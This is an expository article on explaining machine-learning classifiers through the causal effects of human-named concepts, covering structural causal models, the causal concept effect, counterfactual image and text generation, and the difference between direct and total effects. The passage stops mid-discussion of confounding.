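# Explaining a model by the causal effects of real-world concepts on its output, and testing such explanations without ground truth

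## Background: models, concepts and causal effects

Concept-based causal explanation describes a trained machine-learning model by how its output would change if a real-world concept had been different. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as the quality of service in a restaurant or the gender of a job applicant, and that shapes a text or image without being one of its words or pixels. The approach takes its definitions from causal inference, the study of the effects of interventions, and treats an explanation as an estimate of a causal effect. Because the error in an estimate can be measured, researchers can in principle compare the accuracy of different explanation methods.

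Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input and return a vector of scores, one per class. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. For example, a model that predicts the star rating of a restaurant review might return 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.55 and 0.25, in which case the prediction is four stars. The model computes these scores using millions or billions of parameters, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why it predicted four stars. An explanation method is a procedure for working out how much some part or property of the input matters to the model (the explained model, from here on). Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, list transparency, trustworthiness, safety and fairness among the reasons for wanting one. For instance, a firm that screens CVs with a classifier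 may have to find out whether an applicant's gender affects the score, which it can't determine from the classifier's accuracy.

### Features and concepts

Many explanation methods score the importance of each input feature, such as a word in a text or a pixel in an image. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews with human-written variants, tracks four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). Each concept is positive, negative, or unknown if the text doesn't express it. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars out of five. The rating rises to five if the waiter is friendly instead of rude, and drops to two if the lobster is terrible and the rest of the original review is unchanged.

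A feature-based method would probably give the word "rude" a large negative score, which is reasonable for this one sentence. But the score doesn't apply to other reviews that describe the service in different words. Other diners in the same collection praise the service by saying that the server answered all their questions or that the staff honoured every request, and one calls it "horrid". No word is common to all of these. In the toy review, "excellent" describes both the lobster and the decor, so a score for that word mixes food with ambiance. Sometimes no single word expresses the concept. Three of five annotators read "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" as negative about ambiance, while the other two thought it gave no opinion on ambiance.

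Word scores become less useful as texts get longer. The CV-style statements that Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated for their benchmark in *LIBERTy* average 313 words. A recruiter can't use a list of several hundred word scores, but can use a short list of effects for gender, education and work experience.

Concepts have drawbacks, though. Features come with the input, but someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, and the explanation will omit any concept nobody thought of. Concepts are also harder to change. The word "rude" can simply be deleted from a review, but the service can't be edited the same way because it happened in the restaurant, before there was any text. Defining "the same review with better service" therefore requires an account of how a diner's experience leads to a review.

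### From the restaurant to the page

Researchers call that account the data-generating process. In Abraham and colleagues' version, a state of the world U (one diner's experience) determines the values of the four concepts. The concepts and a second background factor, V, produce the text, which goes into the classifier. Wu and colleagues describe V as the writing experience, meaning whatever makes one person write seven words and another write three paragraphs about the same meal.

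A structural causal model writes such a picture as equations. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, divides the variables into endogenous ones, which the model explains, and exogenous ones, background factors it leaves unexplained. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. The equations run only from cause to effect. If a symptom equals some multiple of a disease's severity plus noise, we can rearrange the formula to put severity on the left, but treating the symptom still won't cure the disease. Drawn as a graph, the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect. The strong assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect. Abraham and colleagues draw no arrows between their four concepts, so they assume, for example, that bad service never makes the food worse.

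Real restaurants are messier than that. A slightly richer model, with invented numbers and with zero standing for average quality, could look like this:

- management = u_M
- service = management + u_S
- food = management + 0.5 × service + u_F
- text = g(food, service, ambiance, noise, V)

The u terms are noise with mean zero. If we specify probability distributions for them and for the other background factors, the model becomes a full data-generating process, and we can sample any number of restaurant visits from it.

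Management is a confounder because it is a common cause of service and food, which makes the two go up and down together even where neither affects the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of a job-training programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work anyway. Food is a mediator because some of the effect of service on the review passes through it, as when a slow waiter lets the lobster go cold. In the CV data of Toker and colleagues, gender influences the hiring label only through mediators such as education and work experience.

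Confusing confounders with mediators leads to wrong answers. Comparing restaurants with equally good management removes a distortion, but comparing only visits with equally good food removes part of the effect being measured. The data alone are not enough to tell confounders from mediators, so someone has to judge what causes what. Pearl points out that the old statistical definition of a confounder, roughly a variable associated with both the cause and the outcome, fits any mediator just as well.

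### Seeing and doing

There are two ways to work out how good the food is when the service is good, at level 2 on the invented scale. One is to average the food ratings over all visits where the service happened to be at 2. This is conditioning, which is what ordinary statistics does. The other is to set the service to 2 everywhere, for instance by sending a trained waiter to every restaurant. Pearl writes this as do(service = 2) and defines it as replacing the model's equation for service with the constant 2 and leaving all the other equations unchanged.

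The answers differ. Suppose that management and u_S vary independently and have the same normal distribution around zero. Among restaurants observed with service at 2, half of that score comes from management on average, so management averages 1 and food averages 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Under do(service = 2), the new waiters arrive regardless of who manages the restaurant, so management still averages 0 and food averages 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Someone who only observed restaurants would therefore estimate the effect of service to be twice its true size.

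The average treatment effect is the standard summary of doing. For an outcome Y and a treatment T with two values it is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)],

where E stands for the average over the whole population. The individual treatment effect is the same difference for a single case i, Y_i(1) − Y_i(0): the outcome this case would have with the treatment, minus the outcome it would have without. To explain a model, researchers let a concept play the treatment and the model's output play the outcome.

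Wang and colleagues note that these quantities require a well-defined treatment, one that doesn't come in several versions under a single name. They cite obesity (a body mass index above 30) as a classic example of a treatment that fails this condition. "Poor service" seems to have the same problem, because it covers both a rude waiter and a 45-minute wait, and there is no reason to expect a classifier to respond equally to both.

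### A counterfactual in three steps

Even if we know the average effect of an intervention, we can't tell what would have happened with one particular review. Wang and colleagues relay an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Either call has the same chance of winning, so the interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero. But because you called heads and lost, we know the coin landed tails. The counterfactual effect takes this into account, and it is $10,000 because calling tails would have won.

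In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) gives a three-step procedure for using it. Suppose the lobster review came from a visit with management at 1, service at −2 and food at 2, and we want to know what the diner would have written had service been at 2.

1. Abduction: work out the background noise from what actually happened. The equations give u_M = 1 and u_S = −2 − 1 = −3, so this was a decent restaurant with a waiter far below its usual standard. They also give u_F = 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, a good night in the kitchen. V has to come out of this step too: this diner is terse, and mentions the food first.
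2. Action: replace the equation for service with service = 2.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the old noise. Food is now 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 4, and the text equation, with the same V, yields a new review. It would be something close to the friendly-waiter version, perhaps a little warmer about the lobster.

Toker and colleagues call the result a textual counterfactual. Running the explained model on the new text gives a prediction counterfactual, and the change in the scores is the individual effect of service on the model's output for this review. (*Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* goes through the same kind of arithmetic (2024) on three abstract variables.)

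So "food when service is at 2" has three values: 2 if we observe service at 2, 1 if we set it to 2, and 4 if we imagine that it had been 2 on this visit. The three steps cover all of these cases. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that leaving out the abduction step reduces the procedure to one for interventions, and leaving out the action step reduces it to one for association.

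The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that counterfactual answers depend strongly on the details of the model, including exactly how noise enters it. For example, if waiters had no influence on food, the same visit would imply u_F = 1, and the food would have stayed at 2 whatever the waiter did. Counterfactuals are even harder to compute for actual reviews, because nobody knows the function g that turns a visit into text, or how to recover V from that text.

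### The review that nobody wrote

Nobody can observe the same case both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends fourth grade on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend it on the standard one. Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is to assume that the case stays the same between trials, as people do when they flick a light switch on and off and conclude that the switch controls the light. The other is to estimate the average effect across many cases, by putting some children in one programme and some in the other.

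Wu and colleagues explain why missing counterfactuals are a problem even for neural networks. A network is a deterministic program that anyone with access can run on any text as often as they like, so its response to a counterfactual review is easy to get. But if a diner met a rude waiter and wrote about it, we don't have the review they would have written had the waiter been polite. Researchers therefore use approximate counterfactuals. They have a person or a language model edit the original review, or they look for another diner's review that matches it on every concept except service.

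Holland also held that something can be a cause only if each unit could have received either treatment. By this rule, schooling can be a cause of a student's test score, but the student's race or gender cannot. Toker and colleagues do intervene on gender in the CV case, which is possible because their applicants are simulated and gender is a variable in the simulation. With a real applicant, it is much less clear what the intervention would be. It might mean a different first name on the same CV, or a different life from birth and whatever CV came of it.

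### Local and global explanations

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation concerns one input, for example how much the rude waiter affected the score for this review. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all the inputs it is likely to receive, for example how much service affects this classifier's output in general. Toker and colleagues match local explanations with individual effects and global explanations with average effects, so that each kind has a definite quantity to estimate.

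Global and local explanations can differ because a concept can affect individual predictions even when its average effect is zero. For example, a classifier might raise its score when a review of a bar mentions loud music and lower it by the same amount when a review of a quiet bistro does. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the average effect of noise is zero. A global explanation that omits noise would then be correct, but useless to the bistro's owner. An auditor checking a hiring model for bias will mostly want the global explanation, while a rejected applicant will mostly want the local one.

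Local explanations require stronger evidence than average effects do. An average effect can be estimated by comparing different reviews, as in Holland's second way around the problem, if confounders are controlled. Estimating an individual effect requires the counterfactual text, which doesn't exist, or a good substitute for it. Abraham and colleagues still base their main measure on individual effects, because they consider the most practical question about a model to be why it produced a particular output for an actual input.

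## The causal concept effect and why correlation misleads

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the name causal concept effect, or CaCE, to the average treatment effect of a concept on a classifier's output. They worked with images, and they treat the concepts in a picture (objects, background, lighting) as causes of its pixels. The idea comes from handwriting: someone intends to write a 7, the intention moves the hand, and the hand produces the image. Their structural causal model has two equations:

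- (C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ) = h(ε_C)
- I = g(C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ, ε_I)

Here h is whatever process determines which concepts occur together, g is the process that turns the concepts into an image I, and the ε terms are independent noise. Intervening on C₀ means overwriting the value that h gave it and then running g as usual. For a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), the effect on a classifier f is

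CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)].

If f returns a vector of scores, the effect is a vector too. For a concept with more than two values, we have to say which two we are comparing.

Abraham and colleagues use a version for a single input, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE). If a dining experience u led to the review x_u, the effect of changing concept C to a new value c′ is

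ICaCE_f(x_u, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u).

The last term is the output for the review as written. The other term is an average because the definition fixes the visit (U) but not the writing (V). Toker and colleagues instead fix every background factor. They generate their texts by running a language model deterministically, so each change of concept has exactly one counterfactual text and no average is needed.

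Researchers estimate the ICaCE from a pair of texts, as f(counterfactual) − f(original), and average over many pairs to estimate the CaCE. Abraham and colleagues average only over reviews that originally had the starting value, such as a rude waiter. Toker and colleagues average over every text in the dataset, comparing a version with one value to a version with the other. The two averages will differ if the classifier reacts more strongly to service in the kind of review that originally had a rude waiter.

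### An example by hand

Take the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and its invented scores from the last section. Suppose the same classifier returns the scores in the middle row below when the waiter is friendly.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude waiter (original) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Friendly waiter (counterfactual) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
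| ICaCE | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.31 | +0.45 |

The bottom row is the individual effect of changing the service from negative to positive. Its entries add up to zero because each set of scores adds up to one. To express the effect as a single number, we can multiply each entry by its number of stars and add the results. This gives +0.65, which is the increase in the classifier's expected rating from 3.96 to 4.61.

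In the toy example, the overall rating rose from four stars to five, so the effect of service on the real outcome was one star. Abraham and colleagues define this effect as a separate quantity and calculate it from human ratings, without a model. The ICaCE measures only the effect on the model's output. If a classifier doesn't use information about service, its ICaCE for this pair is zero, and that is the correct explanation of the classifier however much service affects diners' ratings.

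It's easy to mix up these two effects. In *CausalConceptTS*, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024) estimated how much segments of a time series affect a classifier's output. One of their classifiers predicts drought from six months of weather data. Their causal method gave precipitation the largest positive effect, while a correlational method gave it negative scores. They support the causal result by citing research on how precipitation affects real droughts. But that research can't show how this classifier responds to precipitation, since the classifier may have learned something wrong about rain.

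The effect also depends on the data-generating process g, so the expectations in the CaCE have g as a subscript. Goyal and colleagues contrast the natural process behind street photos with a controlled one that pastes a fixed picture of a car onto an existing photo. A classifier might not react to the same car pasted in the same corner every time, but still react to real cars, which cast shadows and hide parts of bicycles. Both results would be correct for the process that produced them. The definition also assumes that we can change one concept without changing the others, which fails if some of the concepts are mutually exclusive.

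### Cars and bicycles

Why not simply check which concepts go along with high scores? Goyal and colleagues answer with an imaginary set of training photos in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An explanation of a classifier should name the concepts that its output depends on.
2. The output depends on a concept if changing the concept, with everything else the same, changes the output.
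3. In real data, concepts tend to occur together, as cars and bicycles do on streets.
4. A classifier trained on such data may still use only one of them. In the example, the photos are varied enough and the classifier good enough that editing the cars out of bicycle photos leaves the "bicycle" score virtually unchanged.
5. A method that only compares outputs across existing photos will nevertheless find higher "bicycle" scores where there are cars.

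So the method will give cars as a reason for the prediction, and by the first two premises they aren't one.

Suppose half of the photos contain a bicycle, half contain a car, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then 90% of the photos with a car also have a bicycle, compared with 10% of the photos without a car. A perfect bicycle detector returns 1 for a bicycle and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 0.9 with cars and 0.1 without, a difference of 0.8, even though cars have no effect on it. Now suppose another detector can't recognise bicycles and returns 0.9 for photos with a car and 0.1 for photos without one. The difference is again 0.8, but here the effect of cars is also 0.8. Comparing the averages would not distinguish these detectors even with millions of photos, but deleting the cars from a handful of photos would, because only the second detector's scores would change.

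I think the second premise is the most open to dispute, because people sometimes do want the correlation. Suppose a hiring model gives women lower scores on average because fewer of them list an engineering degree, but changing only the stated gender on a CV would not alter its score. The gap in average scores still affects the applicants, and an auditor may have good reason to report it. But by this argument, the gap should not be treated as evidence that the model uses the stated gender.

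Goyal and colleagues criticize global explanations in particular. A local explanation concerns one fixed image, whose pixels determine the output, so there is nothing to confound. They note, however, that confounding might return in local methods that alter pixels using a model learned from data. They also explain that the usual statistical remedy, adjusting for confounders, is of little use here because it requires a complete list of them, which nobody has for natural images. Comparing only cases with identical pixels doesn't work either, because the pixels are an effect of the concept.

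### Red bars and green bars

Goyal and colleagues tested the fourth premise, an empirical claim, on a synthetic dataset called BARS. Each image contains one red or green bar. A small network learns to classify the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. Because a program draws the images, the researchers can recolour a bar without changing its position or width. The true CaCE is the average change in the network's output when they recolour the bars in the test images.

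They compare it with a baseline called ConExp, short for conditional expectation, which is the same formula without the do-operator:

ConExp(C, f) = E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

They also compare the causal concept effect with TCAV, an earlier method that scores a concept using a direction in the model's internal representation. When red and green were equally common among horizontal and vertical bars, the true effect of colour and the TCAV score were both zero. They then made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. With enough training data, the network still gave the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so the true effect remained zero, but the TCAV score rose to its maximum of 1.0.

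ConExp can be nonzero for a concept the classifier ignores if that concept is correlated with the class. Suppose 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars are red, the classes are equally large, and a perfect classifier ignores colour. Of the red bars, 60% are horizontal, so their average "horizontal" score is 0.6. Of the green bars, 40% are horizontal, so their average is 0.4. ConExp is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Goyal and colleagues measured a ConExp of 0.21 where the true effect was 0.00 and the TCAV score was 0.76.

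The same calculation works for the other BARS datasets. The third column below shows the ConExp that a perfect, colour-blind classifier would get, calculated from the proportions alone.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | ConExp if colour is ignored | ConExp as measured | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
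| 99% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The measured values are close to the colour-blind ones in every row, including the three where the network uses colour. An accurate classifier's outputs nearly match the labels, so ConExp mostly measures how colour and orientation are correlated in the dataset. We could have predicted its values fairly well without running the network.

The true effects show that the network ignored colour at 90% and relied on it heavily at 98%, so its reliance didn't grow in proportion to the correlation. In the last row, half of the vertical bars are red, but colour is still a useful clue because 98% of green bars are vertical, and the network learned to use it.

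### Estimating the effect with a generative model

No program can redraw a natural photo with one concept changed. As a substitute, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a set of numbers, z. A decoder rebuilds the image from z and from labels that the user supplies, in this case the class and the concept. Ideally z contains everything that the labels leave out, such as the position of the bar, so that switching the concept label and decoding again will change the concept and nothing else. They used the VAE in two ways:

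- **Dec-CaCE** uses only the decoder. It draws z at random, decodes it once with the concept present and once with it absent, runs the classifier on both images, and averages the difference over many draws.
- **EncDec-CaCE** starts from a real image. It encodes the image, flips the concept label, decodes, and compares the classifier's output for the real image with its output for the decoded one.

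Only EncDec-CaCE can estimate an effect for a particular photo. For example, Goyal and colleagues trained a gender classifier on celebrity photos in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. When the VAE removed the glasses from one test photo, the classifier's probability for "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an estimated effect of 0.48. With a 60/40 split in training, removing the glasses from another photo lowered the probability from 0.94 to 0.92.

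Besides BARS, Goyal and colleagues ran the comparison on three datasets. COCO-Miniplaces pastes a cut-out object, such as a dog, onto photos of scenes, always at the same size and in the same place. The classifier has to tell bathrooms from showers, a pair chosen because it is hard to tell apart. With easier pairs, the classifier learned to ignore the object and the true effect was zero, which is more evidence for the fourth premise. CelebA consists of real photos of celebrities. Its classifier predicts gender, and the concept is blonde hair. The table shows the mildest and the most extreme bias for each dataset, where "99/1" means that 99% of the images in one class and 1% in the other contain the concept.

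| Dataset and bias | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS, 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| BARS, 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| COCO-Miniplaces, 99/1 | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, 60/40 | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| CelebA, 99/1 | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 | 0.752 | 1 |

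ConExp is too high in every row. TCAV scores aren't changes in probability, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but a score of 0.76 for a concept with no effect is misleading on any scale. Dec-CaCE is close to the reference in every row.

EncDec-CaCE does much worse where the true effect is known. At 99/1, its estimate is about half the true effect on both BARS and COCO-Miniplaces. On the BARS dataset with 99% and 50% red bars, it estimates 0.04 against a true effect of 0.39, so an auditor who used it would conclude that colour hardly matters.

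Goyal and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it has two likely causes. The encoder sees the original image and may store some of the colour in z, so flipping the label would only partly change the colour. And EncDec-CaCE compares a real image with a decoded one, so any damage the VAE does to the image counts as part of the effect. Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence for the second cause in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*. The VAE they tested on CelebA produced blurred faces, and they attribute most of the visual distance between its counterfactuals and the originals to reconstruction error. However, they measured distances between images, not changes in a classifier's output. Dec-CaCE should suffer less from both problems because its z is random and both of its images come from the decoder.

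On CelebA, EncDec-CaCE looks excellent: 0.513 against 0.523. But here the reference is an approximation too. Nobody can make a real celebrity blonde with everything else unchanged, so Goyal and colleagues edited the hair with StarGAN, an image-to-image generative adversarial network (GAN), and put the results through the EncDec calculation. The close match therefore shows that two image editors agree when used in the same way, and on the datasets with a known answer that way of using a VAE lost half of the effect. Dec-CaCE's 0.585 might be closer to the truth, and there is no way to find out. (Using GANs for this was a natural idea at the time. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) also used one to vary the attributes of a face and measure the effect on a classifier's predictions.)

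Confounding was also easy to handle in the synthetic datasets. In BARS, colour and orientation are correlated only because the researchers chose different proportions of red for each class, and the VAE receives the class, the only confounder, as an input. In CelebA, blonde hair may be correlated with make-up, age or lighting, for which the VAE gets no labels. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume hidden confounding is not significant, and that no statistical test can confirm this assumption.

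The remaining dataset, Colored-MNIST, extends the comparison to a concept with many values. It has handwritten digits in 13 colours, and each digit has a typical colour. The bias is stronger when the colours vary less around the typical one. The score is the average absolute change over the ten class probabilities. At the strongest bias, the true effect was 0.094, and Dec-CaCE gave 0.097, EncDec-CaCE 0.099 and ConExp 0.154. At the weakest bias, the true effect was 0.058, and the three methods gave 0.061, 0.062 and 0.118, in the same order. So EncDec-CaCE is sometimes accurate, but it would be hard to tell when to trust it without knowing the true effects.

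### Two checks and what they miss

For such cases Goyal and colleagues propose two diagnostic tests, each using a concept whose effect we know in advance.

The positive test takes the class itself as the concept. Turning a 3 into a 7 should change the output of any decent digit classifier, so the estimate should be near its upper limit. On Colored-MNIST the limit is 0.2, because if all the probability moves from one digit to another, two of the ten scores change by 1 and the average change is 2/10. The estimate was 0.152. The null test labels each image by a coin toss and estimates the effect of that label, which should be near zero. The estimate was 0.003.

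They warn that a failed test suggests a badly wrong estimate, but an estimate can pass and still be wrong. Suppose a generator trained on the street photos adds a bicycle whenever we ask it for a car. If we ask for a bicycle, it adds one and the "bicycle" score goes up, so it passes the positive test. Changing the random label doesn't change the image, so it also passes the null test. But if we use it to estimate the effect of cars on the bicycle detector, we will get a large number when the true effect is zero.

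The tests miss this because the problem is confounding, and a coin toss isn't correlated with anything. A harder null test would use a concept that is strongly correlated with the class but has no effect on the classifier, like colour in the mildly biased BARS dataset. But outside a simulation, we would have to know a concept's true effect already to be sure that it qualifies. Goyal and colleagues also report the tests only for Colored-MNIST, where both estimators were accurate, so we don't know whether the tests would have detected EncDec-CaCE's failures on BARS.

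### Newer generators

The definitions are still in use, but the VAE results are out of date. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) compared VAEs, hierarchical VAEs and GANs, and noted that nobody had yet conditioned diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, on non-trivial causal graphs. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) did so by attaching a small trainable network to a frozen text-to-image diffusion model and supplying it with concept values from a structural causal model. On CelebA, its realism score, where lower is better, was 8.2, compared with 59.4 for a VAE. When asked to change nothing, it returned an image at a perceptual distance of 0.017 from the original, compared with 0.282 for the VAE. The smaller reconstruction error matters for EncDec-style estimates, which count such errors as part of the effect. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual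 Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build named concepts into the diffusion model so that a user can switch them on and off. For time series, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff had already replaced the VAE with a diffusion model.

Better image generation hasn't solved the problem of concepts that change together. In a basic version of *Causal-Adapter*, adding a beard to a woman's face also made her other features more masculine. The full version adds training terms to reduce this. After edits to the beard, a gender classifier gave the intended answer for 48% of the faces edited by the full version, and for 36% to 50% of those edited by three general-purpose image editors (Nano Banana 2, Qwen-Image-Edit and Flux.1-Kontext-Dev). Some of these errors may be the classifier's, since it may itself treat a beard as a sign of a man, which is the same kind of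 flaw we want to detect in the explained model.

Image editing also involves a trade-off between making the requested change and leaving everything else alone. Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared two ways of editing CelebA photos with the same frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3. One converts the photo to noise and regenerates it with new attributes, and the other, FlowEdit, moves directly from the old image to the new one. When they changed age, both methods were about equally successful, and FlowEdit stayed much closer to the original photo. When they changed baldness, FlowEdit almost always failed, scoring 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.405 for the noise-based method. An edit that fails to make the change pulls the CaCE estimate towards zero, and an edit that changes too much adds the effects of other concepts.

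Even a generator that fits the data perfectly may get counterfactuals wrong, because they depend on details of the causal model that the data may not determine. Vishnubhatla and colleagues note that known conditions rule this out, but developers have to impose them during training, so a model pretrained only to make good images isn't guaranteed to get counterfactuals right.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tests a concept's effect with current tools. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Patients with severe effusion are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down, and a classifier may learn to use the view of the chest as a clue. The researchers simulated ten levels of correlation between view and effusion in the training data, then used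 their generator to change the view in test images. This changed 11% of predictions when there was no added correlation and 47% at the strongest level. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images for all ten classifiers, so it would not have revealed their reliance on the view.

This repeats the design of the BARS experiment with real X-rays, but there is no true effect to compare with. In a separate check of the generator, another classifier recovered the original effusion status in 73% of the images after a change of view, compared with 81% to 83% after a change of sex or age. So the generator may sometimes alter the effusion along with the view, which could account for some of the 11%. The generator is less likely to explain the rise to 47%, because the researchers varied the classifiers' training data. Like Goyal and colleagues, they have to assume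 no unobserved confounders, an assumption they say is probably false for real data.

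## Changing one concept while holding the rest fixed

The causal concept effect compares an input with a version of it in which only one concept has changed. In Goyal and colleagues' equations, the process h sets all the concepts, and the intervention then overwrites one of them and leaves the others unchanged. Changing a single variable in this way is called an atomic intervention.

### One concept at a time

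We can't change one concept while holding the rest fixed when the concepts are mutually exclusive. Suppose a photo dataset has separate labels for blonde hair and black hair. If we switch "blonde hair" on for a black-haired person and leave "black hair" on too, the combination is impossible, but an image generator will still produce an image. An easy fix in this case is to merge the two labels into one concept, hair colour, with several values.

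Merging concepts helps less when they only constrain each other. A CV can truthfully state an age of 19 or twenty years of work experience, but not both. A classifier will still score a CV that states both. That score is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real applicants, because it has never processed such a CV.

Even when a change is possible, it may not be atomic in practice. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* illustrates this with a decision to treat a patient. If the treatment has a placebo effect, the decision affects recovery by a route other than the treatment, so it isn't an atomic intervention on the treatment. Similarly, an editor told to make the waiter friendly may write a more enthusiastic sentence overall, and the classifier may respond to the enthusiasm rather than the service.

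A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept and then makes its prediction from those scores alone, so a user can always make an atomic change by overwriting one score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) compares this with the causal concept effect and notes that if the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear whether changing a score will work as the user intended. The bottleneck model is also a new model, and its behaviour may differ from that of the model we wanted to explain.

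Changing one concept at a time can also miss the effect of concepts when any one of them is enough to produce the same answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured which concepts in a question affect a language model's answer. One of their medical exam questions describes a young woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, refuses hospital meals and insists that she is fat. Suppose a model needs only one of the last two clues to recognise an eating disorder. Deleting either clue alone would leave the diagnosis unchanged, so each would have an effect of zero, even though deleting both would change the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails for correlated concepts, and suggest changing several concepts together.

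### When one concept changes another

If gender affects education, should the education on a CV change when we change the applicant's gender? Suppose half of the applicants are women, and

- 60% of men and 20% of women have an engineering degree, because gender affects what people study
- score = 0.3 + 0.4 × degree − 0.1 × woman

where "degree" and "woman" are each 1 or 0. The average score is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54 for men and 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.28 for women.

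The total effect of changing an applicant from a man to a woman includes everything that follows from the change. It is 0.28 − 0.54 = −0.26. The direct effect leaves the degree as it was and is only −0.10. The other −0.16 passes through education, which is a mediator here. For a single input, Matton and colleagues write the two effects like this, where Y is the model's answer, U the state of the world and V everything in the text apart from the concepts:

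- total: E[Y | do(C = c′), U = u] − E[Y | do(C = c), U = u]
- direct: E[Y | do(C = c′, other concepts and V unchanged)] − E[Y | do(C = c, other concepts and V unchanged)]

Goyal and colleagues' equations give the direct effect, because they overwrite the concept only after h has set all the others. But if we write the data-generating process with an arrow from gender to education, the same CaCE formula gives the total effect. Two researchers can therefore both report "the causal concept effect of gender" for this classifier, with one getting −0.10 and the other −0.26.

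This also complicates the earlier example of a hiring model that gives women lower scores only because fewer of them have an engineering degree. If gender affects who studies engineering, the gap is a causal effect of gender, not just the correlation it looked like. Gender has no direct effect on the score, because the model never uses the stated gender, but it has a nonzero total effect through the degree.

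The right effect to measure depends on what we want to know. A lawyer who asks whether the model treats two CVs differently when only the applicant's gender differs needs the direct effect. A firm that wants to know how the model's scores would change if gender had no influence on anything needs the total effect. Matton and colleagues choose the direct effect because they compare it with the reasons a language model gives for its answer, and they expect those reasons to mention the concepts that directly influenced the answer. Toker and colleagues, by contrast, let a change of gender alter their simulated applicants' education and work experience.

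The direct effect also depends on which concepts are on the list. Suppose a woman's CV mentions that she plays netball. If hobbies are on the list, they are held fixed when gender is changed, so netball stays in the CV. If they aren't, an editor may treat netball as part of how the CV expresses gender and replace it with rugby. The direct effect can also differ between applicants. If the classifier lowered its score by 0.1 only for women with a degree, the direct effect would be −0.1 for applicants with a degree and zero for everyone else.

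Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same choice with a medical example in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*. A patient writes to a doctor about a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and a classifier suggests diseases. Coughing can make the throat sore. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a version with a milder cough and everything else fixed, it rewrote only the part about the cough. When they told it that the cough could affect the throat, one of its two versions made the sore throat milder and the other left it almost unchanged.

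Either version could be right for this patient, but the average total effect depends on how often each occurs. Gat and colleagues warn that a language model may get these proportions wrong, and suggest weighting the versions differently to correct for this. Estimating the direct effect doesn't require these proportions.

### Back doors

Confounders can bias our estimate of an effect when we compare texts that different people wrote. In the hiring example, the effect of a degree on the score is 0.4 by construction. Applicants with a degree score 0.675 on average and those without score 0.233, a difference of 0.44. This estimate is too high because 75% of the applicants with a degree are men, compared with 33% of the others, and men score higher even with the same education. Gender is the confounder here, and education mediates its effect on the score.

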